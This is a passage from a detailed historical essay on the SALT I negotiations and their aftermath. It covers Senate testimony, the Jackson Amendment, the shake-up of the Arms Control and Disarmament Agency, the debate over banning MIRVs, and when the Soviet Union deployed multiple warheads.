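William Van Cleave, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, made the fullest version of the argument before the Senate Armed Services Committee on July 25. He had worked at the Pentagon from 1969 to 1971 and advised the SALT delegation. The committee's chairman, John Stennis, left for the Senate floor, so Jackson did the questioning. Many of Jackson's questions were statements for Van Cleave to confirm. The transcript, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, is still useful because Van Cleave (1972) checked the administration's forecasts against earlier ones from the Pentagon.

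Officials were now warning that without an agreement the Soviets would build 1,000 more ICBMs and have more than 90 modern missile submarines within five years. In the spring of 1971, however, the defense secretary had told the committee that the Soviets might have 50 such submarines by mid-1975. At eight more a year, they would have 66 by mid-1977, and the Pentagon's 1972 report implied about 69. The agreement allowed 62. In the same report, the Pentagon had said that the Soviets might have finished deploying their current types of ICBM, and that it expected better missiles more than additional ones. Van Cleave's submarine figures are close to the 66 to 71 implied by the CIA's count of Soviet launchers, so he was probably right that the freeze prevented little.

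Van Cleave preferred to compare the agreement with the situation in November 1969, when the talks began. The Soviets then had about as many ICBMs as the United States and had only just begun to deploy modern missile submarines, so a freeze would have kept some of the American lead. But he also said that the Soviets had never shown any interest in equal levels. His comparison shows how much the American position had worsened, but not that Nixon could have gotten a better bargain.

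Jackson then asked about replacing missiles in existing silos. If the Soviets put a new missile in each of their 313 large silos over five years, they would install about 60 a year, which Van Cleave agreed was somewhat faster than they had deployed the SS-9. Replacing the SS-11s as well could take up nearly all their capacity to produce ICBMs, so a ban on new silos would hardly slow the Soviets if they planned to spend those years replacing missiles in old ones.

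More accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs might then be able to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. When Jackson asked Smith in October 1970 what the United States could do about such a threat, Smith said it could strengthen its silos, deploy up to 250 large missiles, or move part of the force to sea. By July 1972, the United States had given up all of these options except strengthening its silos. It could not trade Minuteman missiles for additional submarines, it had declared its opposition to mobile ICBMs, and the ABM Treaty let it defend only one missile field. Van Cleave feared that the country would have little choice but to adopt "launch on warning". Under that policy, it would fire its missiles before incoming warheads arrived, and a false alarm could start a war.

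The American lead in warheads did not reassure Van Cleave either. He said that the number of warheads before a Soviet attack was "almost irrelevant" and that what mattered was how many would survive it. A Poseidon submarine with 16 missiles of ten warheads each carries 160 warheads, but the other side might see it as a single target. This is a good objection to counting warheads in a silo or a port, but a weaker one for a submarine on patrol, because an attacker has to find it first.

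He imagined the Soviets destroying the American land-based missiles with perhaps a quarter or a fifth of their force and keeping the rest in reserve. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles would be useful mainly against cities, and firing them would bring Soviet retaliation against American cities. Van Cleave doubted that a president would fire them. Jackson thought a threat that a president was unlikely to carry out was hardly a credible deterrent. Whether the Soviets ever came close to being able to make such an attack is a question about the later 1970s.

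The two men also thought the numbers would matter even without a war. Van Cleave said that by approving the agreement, Congress would give an unfavorable balance "our stamp of approval", and that other governments would take it as a sign of American weakness. While teaching in Europe that summer, he had found defense specialists there worried about whether the United States would still protect them. Defense Secretary Laird had similarly testified in February that having substantially fewer missile submarines than the Soviets could have a "tremendous effect" on American foreign policy.

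Jackson's example was less persuasive. He recalled that the Soviets had sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, when the United States had about seven times as many strategic weapons, and Van Cleave agreed that the Soviets would take greater risks once they were ahead. But if a seven-to-one American lead did not deter them in 1962, the ratio may not have had much influence on the risks they took.

Van Cleave would not recommend approving the agreements, though he could not imagine the Senate rejecting them. He advised senators who voted for them to insist that the Interim Agreement remain temporary and to fund new weapons. He also asked why the Soviets should give up in the next talks what they had refused to give up in these. The only leverage he saw was for the United States to show it would improve its own forces in the meantime.

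### The administration's answer

Before leaving Moscow, Kissinger had drafted a reply to Jackson's statement. He did not dispute the four-to-one ratio in payload, but compared the agreement with having none. He estimated that the Soviets would have some 25 fewer submarines than they could otherwise have built. Van Cleave's figures would put the difference at four to seven. Kissinger conceded that Soviet MIRVs were a problem, but said only a ban on MIRVs could have solved it, and he considered a ban unobtainable. He wanted to ask Jackson whether he had supported a faster submarine program, or any other program that Congress might have approved and that would have changed the numbers within five years.

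This was a hard question for Jackson, who had no quick way to build launchers either, but it was also awkward for the administration to raise. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress at the State Department, had identified the weak point in the administration's case in a memorandum he sent Haig on May 25, titled "Sowing the Public and Congressional Soil for SALT", which Kieninger quotes. Wright expected people to ask why the Soviets could have more launchers. He wrote that pointing to the Soviets' active building program and the lack of an American one would convince only "the most sophisticated 5%" of the population, a figure that was a guess. Everyone else would say, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

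The administration could fairly say that the agreement had not created the gap, but most of it had opened since Nixon took office. The Soviets had about 1,040 ICBM launchers when the talks began and 1,618 working or under construction when they ended. They may already have started some of the additional silos by November 1969. The United States had stopped increasing its own ICBM force under Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, but Nixon still had three years in which to ask for a program.

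On June 12, officials met at the White House to plan how to win congressional support. Every witness would get a fact sheet with agreed figures for warheads, submarine tubes and similar items, according to the CIA's *LIG Meeting re Handling of SALT Agreement with the Congress* (1972). In the Senate, they relied almost entirely on Stennis and Hugh Scott, the Republican leader.

### What the amendment asked for

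Jackson could not have defeated the agreements. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 on August 3. The Interim Agreement was not a treaty and needed only a joint resolution of both houses, which Jackson set out to amend. His amendment, as quoted in Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed to the Soviets.

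The Jackson Amendment was advice about the next treaty and did not change the Interim Agreement. A president who later accepted unequal ceilings would not have broken the law. But the advice mattered politically because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block one if all 100 voted.

The word "intercontinental" excluded the forward-based aircraft that the Soviets wanted to count. Otherwise the amendment did not specify what should be equal, and Jackson's explanations on the Senate floor changed over five weeks. On August 3 he asked for the two sides to have the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On August 11 he wanted equal launchers, but with throw-weight taken into account. He repeated this on August 14, but also spoke more loosely that day of levels of intercontinental weapons. By September 7 he said the forces to be equal were ICBMs,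 SLBMs and intercontinental bombers.

| What Jackson wanted to equalize | Date in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based and sea-based missiles | August 3 | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Launchers, allowing for throw-weight | August 11 and 14 | 1 unit of payload | about 4 units, by Jackson's ratio |
| Missiles and intercontinental bombers | September 7 | about 2,160 | about 2,500 |

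The choice of definition mattered. Adding about 450 American B-52s and 145 Soviet bombers reduces the Soviet lead from 38 percent to about 16 percent. Allowing for throw-weight increases the Soviet lead, so equality would have required the Soviets to accept smaller missiles, or fewer of them than the Americans had. None of the definitions included warheads, the measure on which the United States was furthest ahead.

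Krepon thinks that Jackson kept the wording flexible so that he could later judge whether a treaty met his standard. This is plausible, though Jackson may also have been looking for votes. A total that included bombers counted one of the American advantages the administration had been pointing to, and it was easier to negotiate than equal throw-weight.

### How the amendment passed

Jackson's first version went further, warning that if the Soviets endangered American strategic forces, even by steps that the agreement permitted, "this would be ground for abrogating the agreement". Dobrynin complained to Kissinger within days. He said that Brezhnev and Nixon had signed the agreement together, and asked how the Americans would feel if the Soviets attached reservations of their own. Kissinger replied that the administration was neutral, but Dobrynin did not believe that Scott would have put his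 name to the text without White House support. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the exchange. Its notes also quote Kissinger's aide Sonnenfeldt, who suggested telling Dobrynin that "we did not put Jackson up to the resolution" and that the White House was trying to soften the language. On August 4, Nixon and Kissinger discussed deleting the clause, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's log.

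Jackson dropped the threat of abrogation, and the administration then backed numerical equality as a goal for the next talks. The *Baltimore Sun* found it odd that, while the White House was endorsing equal numbers in the Senate, a Pentagon spokesman was saying that SALT ruled out superiority in missile numbers and so "we are recommending technological superiority". The Pentagon wanted new multiple warheads that could destroy silos and command centers. The two positions were compatible if the administration wanted both equal launchers and better warheads, but Moscow was unlikely to consider that equality.

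The amendment's opponents wanted the Senate to approve the agreement without such instructions. J. William Fulbright's Foreign Relations Committee had sent the agreement to the floor with no reservations. On August 3, before debate on Jackson's text had properly begun, Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota told the Senate that the two countries were roughly equal and that the United States had enough weapons for war and for diplomacy. He warned that if it tried to regain superiority, the Soviets would try to catch up and perhaps overtake it. His warning applied to Jackson's proposal even though Jackson could say he was asking only for equality, because equal numbers of launchers would have meant an American lead while only the Americans had MIRVs.

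Edmund Muskie of Maine said in the Congressional Record for the same day that arms control agreements had too often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered by the formal agreement", and that this might be happening again. Jackson had made much the same prediction in May. Muskie wanted both countries to hold back on new offensive weapons. He argued that MIRVs had made sense as a way to overwhelm large missile defenses, and that the ABM Treaty had now ruled out such defenses. Jackson, however, did not expect the Soviets to hold back, and wanted equal ceilings and new American weapons.

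The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35. September 14 is the better supported date for the vote. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, gives that date and cites the page of the Congressional Record. Krepon, writing 37 years later, gives September 11 without a source.

The House had passed its own resolution on August 18 by 330 to 7 (Voteview, House Vote 566) and now had to decide whether to accept the Senate's changes. On September 18, Nixon telephoned Jackson. A minute after that call ended, he was discussing the amendment and the House with William Timmons, his chief lobbyist in Congress, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 781, Conversation 25*. The White House was no longer neutral, whatever Kissinger had told Dobrynin in August. The House accepted the Senate's version on September 25 by 308 to 4 (Voteview,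 House Vote 594), and Nixon signed it on September 30.

The signed resolution, as printed by the U.S. Congress (1972), opens with passages from a declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev had also signed in Moscow. One passage bases the security interests of both countries on "the principle of equality". The Soviets had therefore accepted equality in general terms, but they thought American bases and allied submarines entitled them to more launchers.

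### The arms control officials who left

Nixon spoke at the signing ceremony at 10:05 that morning. Within half an hour he was in the Oval Office, discussing with Kissinger and Jackson who should work on arms control. The log in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 789, Conversation 4* lists the amendment, ACDA, and Raymond Garthoff, a member of the SALT delegation. The entries under Garthoff's name are "possible firing", "timing" and "1972 election". The three men also discussed Edward Rowny, an Army lieutenant general. Nixon and Jackson met again on December 13, and the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 822-11* lists "Jackson's recommendations" on ACDA, followed by the agency's elimination, staff and budget. The logs list only topics, so they don't show who proposed what.

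Smith resigned in January 1973. U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat, took over the SALT delegation but not ACDA, so the agency no longer led the talks. Luther Carter reported in *Arms Control Agency* (*Science*, 1973) that the agency's budget was falling from $10 million to $6.6 million and its spending on outside research from $2 million to $500,000. The White House had forced out much of the senior staff and asked all 15 members of the agency's advisory committee to resign. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation scholar who had questioned the theory of mutual deterrence, became the agency's director in July.

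Jackson clearly had a part in this. Nixon let him choose Rowny as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, an "unusual privilege" according to the OSD Historical Office's history of the Pentagon. The White House consulted him before nominating Iklé, whom he warmly endorsed. He also said openly that ACDA had a selfish interest in reaching agreements and should not run negotiations.

The blog post *cleaning house* (2010) quotes the memoir of Garthoff, who lost his own position in the purge. Garthoff wrote that in a private conversation in the White House Rose Garden, Nixon agreed to replace the delegation and accept a version of the amendment in return for Jackson's support for the SALT agreements and the Trident submarine. He believed that Jackson had prompted the purge. The blog's author searched Nixon's papers for several days and found few documents on the affair.

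Nixon and Kissinger had their own reasons to want changes at ACDA and in the delegation. Smith had clashed with Kissinger, and ACDA had annoyed both men by warning against leaving multiple warheads unlimited, according to Krepon's *ACDA*. Nixon was also dismissing officials across the government after his re-election. The columnist Marquis Childs described the same upheaval in other agencies, in an article that Muskie (1973) put into the Congressional Record as *Arms Control*. William Foster, ACDA's first director, told Carter that nobody seemed to know who was behind the cuts. The logs make it likely that Jackson pressed for the changes, and Nixon probably needed little persuading. The evidence for an explicit trade of officials for votes is Garthoff's word.

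## The case for banning MIRVs while only one side had them

Jackson expected the American lead in MIRVs to disappear once the Soviets learned to make them. Gerard Smith's agency, ACDA, had made much the same forecast in 1969, but Smith wanted to trade the lead away while it was still worth something. Under the trade he wanted, both countries would give up MIRVs, and the Soviets would stop adding launchers.

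Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests by both sides. Kissinger advised Nixon that a halt "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions", according to Kieninger. In June, 45 members of Congress warned that "the nuclear genie will be out of the bottle" once MIRV tests were complete and large missile defenses were under construction. In April 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution to suspend the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution was advisory, as the Jackson Amendment would be two years later.

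Two of Kissinger's aides, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Laurence Lynn, also came to favor Smith's plan. In June 1969, Lynn relayed the main argument for it, which was that if 400 SS-9s could deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against the Minuteman force, "a MIRV ban looks good". That would be about three warheads for every American silo.

### "Stop Where We Are"

Smith called his plan "Stop Where We Are" and sent it to Secretary of State William Rogers on May 9, 1969. Each side would keep the missiles, bombers and defenses it had and add no more. Neither could test new types of missile or re-entry vehicle, which ruled out MIRVs. Both could continue laboratory research and test-fire their existing missiles to make sure they still worked.

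Officials from the main agencies discussed the plan on June 19, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record the arguments. ACDA calculated that 79 percent of America's 1,054 land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44 percent without any agreement, a difference of roughly 370 missiles. It also found that even if the Soviets cheated by secretly adding 300 ICBMs or 500 defensive interceptors, American retaliation would still exceed the level that former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had considered sufficient.

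Smith argued that a broad freeze was easier to check than a narrow one. If a game prohibits all moves, he said, a player who makes one is easy to catch. R. Jack Smith of the CIA agreed that any new deployment or test would be suspicious. Lynn objected that the Soviets might find a fault in the SS-9 and improve its accuracy while running tests to fix it. The Americans would have stopped their own programs and could not respond without breaking the agreement, so even small and ambiguous Soviet activities would worry them. This objection is fair, and it applies to any freeze that leaves a country without a program to fall back on.

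Major General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which he said was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that arms control was about controlling technology, and cited the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. Sonnenfeldt suggested that the United States might not want to limit some weapons even if it could verify the limits perfectly. Smith doubted that the Americans could exempt only the weapons that favored them.

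Smith gave his best-known argument on July 17, when Kissinger asked why anyone should prefer a comprehensive agreement to a limited one. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for that day, Smith replied that leaving some weapons "in the open" would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and that governments might fool themselves into thinking they had accomplished something. He added that even a limited agreement would give the Soviets a large prize, recognition as America's equal, and that Washington should get more in return than a freeze on ICBMs. The agreement that Nixon signed in 1972 also froze submarine launchers, but it did not limit MIRVs, the channel that worried Smith.

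Nixon did not let Smith offer the plan to the Soviets. Smith then suggested a smaller trade, in which both sides would suspend tests of multiple warheads if the Soviets started no new ICBM or submarine launchers. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Wheeler (1969) argued that the United States should halt its own launchers in return for a halt to Soviet launchers, but the United States was not building any. That November, Smith told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was the "only thing the Soviets might think an adequate quid pro quo".

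The smaller trade would also have eased the problem Jackson later complained about. The Soviets had about 1,040 ICBM launchers when the talks opened in November 1969, and in August Wheeler had counted some 300 more under construction. If the Soviets had stopped starting new silos that summer, they would probably have ended with no more than about 1,340 launchers instead of 1,618.

### Why a ban had to come before the tests were finished

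A country that wants MIRVs has to test them in flight, because engineers cannot be confident that the bus will aim each warhead correctly until they have fired missiles over long distances and seen where the warheads land. Other countries can observe these flights from outside the testing country. Wheeler accepted that the United States could detect a full series of Soviet MIRV tests at ICBM range if the Soviets kept testing as they had so far. He was less confident that it could detect tests conducted in other ways.

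Once a MIRV design works, workers can assemble the buses indoors and fit them under nose cones, where satellites cannot count the warheads. Wheeler saw "little prospect" of finding out how many deployed Soviet missiles had MIRVs.

To check a ban on deployment, inspectors would have to visit missile sites and look under the nose cones. Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's bureau of politico-military affairs, thought the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. Americans had doubts too. At the July 17 meeting, Smith asked how much secret design information the United States would have to show Soviet inspectors. John McCloy, a veteran of earlier disarmament talks, recalled that when Washington had studied inspections on American soil, the Atomic Energy Commission and members of Congress had been especially reluctant. The Soviets had resisted inspection so stubbornly that the Americans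 had gotten credit for proposing it without having to accept it.

The workable way to ban MIRVs was to ban their flight tests. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, wanted to forbid testing every kind of multiple warhead, including those that could not be aimed separately, as well as warheads that could maneuver. He also thought it desirable to allow other missile tests only if the country conducting them announced them in advance and used agreed ranges. A country that could not test MIRVs would be unlikely to rely on them in war, even if it had secretly built some.

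A test ban works only while the other side still needs to test. The United States flew its first MIRV in August 1968. By June 1969 it had carried out seven test flights with Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. In March 1970 Spiers wrote that the United States could stop testing and still deploy MIRVs with confidence. He believed that Soviet tests had not gone so far, though the Defense Department disagreed. Washington could therefore still get a ban it could check. But because American testing was nearly complete, Moscow would have had to trust that the Minuteman missiles carried single warheads, or rely on what it could learn from American budgets and newspapers.

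Spiers recognized that the Soviets might reject a ban that prevented them from catching up. He called this a problem of negotiation and not of verification, "at least so far as we are concerned", though the Soviets would have seen it as both. The best time for a mutual test ban was probably the summer of 1969, when Nixon was turning down Smith's proposals.

### The offers of April 1970

The first round of talks, in Helsinki in November and December 1969, did not cover MIRVs. Nixon had refused to let the American delegation explore Soviet views on them, and the Soviets did not bring them up. Before the next round, Kissinger (1970), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, asked officials to prepare four possible positions. Three of them permitted MIRVs. The other, known as option C, would have banned MIRVs and allowed either no missile defenses or a small system around each capital.

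Kieninger writes that Kissinger chose option B, but that option permitted MIRVs. Kieninger then describes a MIRV ban and a freeze at 1,710 launchers followed by cuts of 100 a year for seven years, which are terms from options C and D. The Soviets replied by proposing their own MIRV ban.

| | American offer | Soviet offer | Could the other side check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Yes, for the most part |
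| Production | Allowed | Banned | No |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | Not after successful tests |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | Does not apply |

Each side proposed terms that left it free to do what it most needed. Under the American terms, the Soviets could not have developed a MIRV, while the United States could have kept its tested design and continued to make and store the parts. If the agreement had collapsed, the Americans could have installed MIRVs quickly, while the Soviets would have had to begin testing. Under the Soviet terms, the United States would have had to stop producing MIRVs while the Soviets caught up in testing. After that, neither side could have told whether the other was cheating.

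The American offer had more conditions, some of which Michael Krepon lists in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Soviets would have had to accept inspection of their anti-aircraft missiles, limit improvements to them and dismantle early-warning radars. The Americans feared that the Soviets might turn their large network of anti-aircraft missiles into a defense against ballistic missiles.

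### Whether the American offer was meant to fail

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress and to be unacceptable in Moscow. The administration said that it had tried to limit MIRVs and that the Soviets had refused.

There is good evidence for Kieninger's view of the motive. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kissinger had wondered aloud at the July 1969 meeting whether a ban on testing needed on-site inspection at all, yet the offer nine months later required it. In a passage of his memoirs that Krepon quotes, Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Kissinger knew Moscow could not accept the inspections. He also remembered Kissinger joking that the Soviets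 were very smart to suggest banning something the Americans had and they did not.

The United States had an ordinary reason to leave production out of its offer, since nobody could see into a factory, though Kieninger treats the omission as a device to make sure the Soviets would refuse. The Joint Chiefs had been asking for on-site inspection since the Johnson administration, and Allison said he would personally accept it in the United States. Some of the people behind the demand for inspection were probably sincere, even if the White House found it convenient for other reasons.

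The official account is narrowly accurate, because the Soviets did turn down what Washington offered. Kissinger went further in 1983, writing in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration had hinted at discussing a MIRV ban and Moscow had not responded. This is hard to believe, because the American delegation had no authority to explore the subject in 1969, and the Soviets made a formal proposal on it in April 1970, which they renewed that November.

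No one knows how Moscow would have answered a better offer, but McCloy wanted to find out. He chaired the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of outside advisers to the president. The panel was not dovish, and its members included Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state; Lauris Norstad, a former NATO commander; and James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser. In March 1970 the committee had urged Nixon to seek a MIRV ban, and in June it had told him that on-site inspection would add little to American confidence in such a ban.

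By December the Soviets had begun what looked like MIRV tests on the SS-9. On December 1 McCloy wrote to Nixon that the last chance to prevent a working Soviet MIRV was "rapidly slipping away". He pointed out that the United States had never proposed a flight-test ban that did not require on-site inspection. The Soviets had implied that they opposed a test ban, but they had not refused one that left out on-site inspection and included the production ban they had asked for. McCloy wrote that "no one can know" how Soviet leaders would respond until they received a precise and negotiable proposal.

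The committee suggested a temporary standstill to get around the American head start. The Soviets would stop flight tests, and the United States would accept some restraint on deploying its MIRVs while the two governments looked for a permanent ban. If the Soviets resumed testing, the Americans would notice and could quickly resume deployment. McCloy thought a standstill would be useful even if it only held Soviet MIRVs at a primitive level. He also wanted Nixon to appeal directly to the Soviet leaders if their negotiators were not interested.

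McCloy's main reason for a ban was the danger to Minuteman. Once the Soviets had accurate MIRVs, the United States would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacements or defenses, rely on bombers and submarines alone, or adopt launch on warning, which the committee considered very hazardous. The committee preferred to spend the money on conventional forces. McCloy also warned that people might call an agreement "cynical and deceptive" if it let both sides multiply their warheads. He thought the Soviets had many of the same reasons to want a ban, because they kept a larger share of their missiles on land, where American MIRVs could threaten them.

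Kissinger (1970) replied on December 24 that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" when the Americans probed it, and that he doubted the renewed proposal was serious. American Minuteman IIIs were already going into their silos when he wrote. He said the administration was studying the question again, but it never offered the Soviets a test ban without inspection.

### The case for keeping MIRVs

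The original argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm a missile defense. A defender with 100 interceptors might stop 100 single warheads, but not 300. The Soviets had begun building a defense around Moscow in the mid-1960s, and Johnson had approved the American MIRV program in 1965 partly in case that defense grew. In March 1970, Spiers estimated that the Moscow system had 64 launchers. The Soviets had not started any others, but he estimated that without an agreement they could have up to 2,100 launchers by the end of the decade.

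This was a good reason to keep MIRVs until the Soviets agreed to limit their defenses, but a much weaker one if they did, which is why Spiers wanted to limit MIRVs and defenses together. By the end of 1970 Moscow had accepted in principle that each side could defend only its capital, and the ABM Treaty later held defenses to a low level. There was still some danger that the Soviets would improve their anti-aircraft missiles, but McCloy's committee concluded that additional limits could make this "largely theoretical" risk very low.

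In a July 1970 memorandum that Kieninger quotes, David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviets kept an antimissile system around Moscow. This suggests that by then Soviet missile defense was partly a justification for a program the Pentagon wanted anyway.

Wheeler also thought the United States needed MIRVs to cover the growing number of Soviet targets. He pointed out that a ban on testing multiple warheads would stop trials of the Polaris A3, which carried a cluster of three warheads and made up most of the American submarine force. And he distrusted informal moratoriums, because in 1961 the Soviets had ended one on nuclear explosions without warning and carried out 113 tests within a year. This is a weak argument against a formal treaty, or against a standstill that let the Americans resume deployment as soon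 as they saw a Soviet test.

The Pentagon was less united than Wheeler's memorandum suggests. In June 1969, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird* left open whether the United States could eventually accept a MIRV ban. By September, Laird opposed one, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defenses well enough.

In the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, Green and Long argue more broadly that successive administrations believed the nuclear balance would have appeared to tilt toward Moscow without MIRVs, which might have unsettled America's allies and tempted the Soviets to use nuclear threats. In the same volume, the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the Soviets built MIRVs above all to catch up with the United States, and that early limits would have made the rivalry much less intense and dangerous. Green and Long's point is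 strongest if the alternative was for the Americans to give up MIRVs while the Soviets kept adding launchers, but Smith had proposed stopping both.

The hardest objection for Smith to answer was that the Soviets might never have accepted a freeze while they were behind. They had rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964. Kissinger remarked at the June 1969 meeting that "Stop Where We Are" would work to America's net advantage, and that this might make it hard to negotiate. The Soviets were then close to equality in ICBMs but well behind in submarines, bombers and MIRV technology. Smith had heard that lower-level Soviet officials were saying a MIRV test ban could come quickly, but he dismissed this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed. The odds may well have been poor, but Washington would have risked little by making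 the offer in 1969, since it could have gone on testing if the Soviets said no.

### Kissinger's regret

Kissinger later doubted the decision. At a background briefing for reporters on December 3, 1974, he said he wished he had thought more in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, places the briefing in Vladivostok, but the summit there was in November, so either the date or the location is probably wrong.

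ACDA had described the implications of MIRVs in 1969 and McCloy had done so in 1970. Krepon notes that Kissinger himself wrote to Nixon on July 13, 1970, about the danger to American ICBMs once the Soviets had MIRVs. Kissinger seems to have understood the problem but given it less weight than the Soviet missiles entering service at a rate of 200 to 300 a year.

His later remarks were more guarded. In 1979 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would be better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs, but he didn't say whether they could have. In the 1983 essay he wrote that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach", but he also noted that Johnson had made the original decision and defended Nixon's choice to go ahead. He explained that MIRV was the only funded offensive program the United States could use to answer the Soviet buildup, and that the administration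 had doubted Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. But McCloy's letter of December 1970 had reported that the intelligence agencies agreed Soviet warheads might be that accurate by the end of 1972.

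## How long the American lead lasted

Nixon kept the MIRVs that Smith had wanted to trade away, and in 1972 his administration cited them to Congress as a reason to accept fewer launchers than the Soviets. The Interim Agreement fixed the number of Soviet launchers but let the Soviets put more warheads on each one, so the bargain's value to the United States depended on how long the Soviets took to add them.

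### The condition for accepting fewer launchers

A country with fewer launchers than its rival can still have as many warheads, provided that

own launchers × own warheads per launcher ≥ rival's launchers × rival's warheads per launcher.

A country that accepts fewer launchers because it leads in warheads needs that lead to last through the agreement and for as long as it would take to respond if the agreement ended. If the lead ran out on the day the agreement expired, the country would be behind in both launchers and warheads, with nothing ready to deploy.

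Haig's letter to Reagan put the American total at 5,900 warheads. The Soviets had 2,347 launchers if they had 1,607 ICBMs and 740 submarine tubes, so to match the Americans they needed an average of

5,900 ÷ 2,347 = 2.5 warheads per launcher.

The official count of 1,618 ICBMs gives the same answer to one decimal place. With Haig's figure of 3,700 warheads, the Soviets would already have had 1.6 per launcher. But the Pentagon's published count for mid-1972 was 5,700 American warheads and 2,500 Soviet ones, or about 1.1 per Soviet launcher. Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reprint the Pentagon's series in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990), a compilation of yearly totals.

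The Soviets could not have reached an average of 2.5 warheads per launcher with their heavy missiles alone. If they had put eight warheads on each of 313 heavy missiles and one on every other launcher, they would have had 4,538 warheads, an average of 1.9. To reach 5,900, they would have had to put six warheads on each of about 710 missiles and one on each of the rest, which meant using the silos for light missiles too. The Americans were also still adding warheads. They would have about 7,600 on missiles when they finished their conversion program, and the Soviets would then need an average of 3.2 to match them.

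The United States could respond fairly quickly by adding warheads to its existing missiles, but it could not have a new submarine until after the agreement expired in October 1977.

### When the Soviets got MIRVs

In 1969 ACDA had expected the Soviets to be able to put eight warheads on a heavy missile by 1978. In October 1972 the CIA still saw no working Soviet MIRV, and thought the Soviets would need at least two years of flight tests to develop one. The SS-9 tests that had worried McCloy in 1970 had not produced a missile that could aim its warheads separately. The Soviets began testing true MIRVs in 1973 on three new missiles. The SS-18 replaced the SS-9, and the SS-17 and SS-19 replaced many of the SS-11s.

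Some sources date the first Soviet deployment of MIRVs to 1974 and others to 1975. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, settled the question with Soviet records he found in an archive at Stanford University. His table of the Soviet force lists ten SS-18s with eight warheads each in 1974. The first 60 SS-19s, with six warheads each, and the first ten SS-17s, with four each, appear in 1975. Norris and Cochran, who relied mostly on American government figures, list no Soviet MIRVs at the end of 1974, probably because the ten missiles were easy to miss or were not yet counted as operational. The Soviet Union therefore deployed the eight-warhead missile about four years earlier than ACDA had forecast.

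An encyclopedia article, *SALT Treaties*, puts the American lead in MIRVs at five years. That is correct for flight tests, which the Americans began in 1968 and the Soviets in 1973. The lead in deployment was four years on land, where the first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in August 1970, and about six years at sea. The first submarine with Poseidon missiles went on patrol in March 1971, and Soviet submarines did not carry clearly more warheads than they had missile tubes until 1977.

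The technical monopoly had therefore ended by 1974, three years before the agreement was due to expire. The Soviets remained behind in accuracy for much longer.

American intelligence analysts had forecast the arrival of Soviet MIRVs fairly well. A CIA review from 1989 found that they had predicted the date well in advance, and that the actual number of Soviet weapons fell between their high and low projections from 1970 to 1977. By the middle of the decade, the projections were accurate partly by luck, because two errors canceled out. The analysts expected the Soviets to replace their missiles much faster than they did, but assumed about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviets eventually deployed.

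### How the SS-19 got around the limit on heavy missiles

The analysts did not foresee the size of the new missiles. The SS-19 had about 50 percent more volume than the SS-11, but the Soviets could treat it as light because the negotiators had never agreed on a definition of a heavy missile. They had instead limited increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 percent.

A CIA review of February 1976, *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, found that no one had expected the Soviets to increase a missile's volume greatly without widening its silo. The Soviets presumably did this by leaving less empty space around the missile. The percentages in the rule also allowed more growth than they seemed to, because a missile that grew by 15 percent in both length and diameter would have 1.15³, or about 1.52, times its old volume.

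In May 1972 Kissinger told Haig to answer Jackson by citing the limit on silos and the American statement about the volume of future missiles, but neither kept the Soviet Union from deploying the SS-19.

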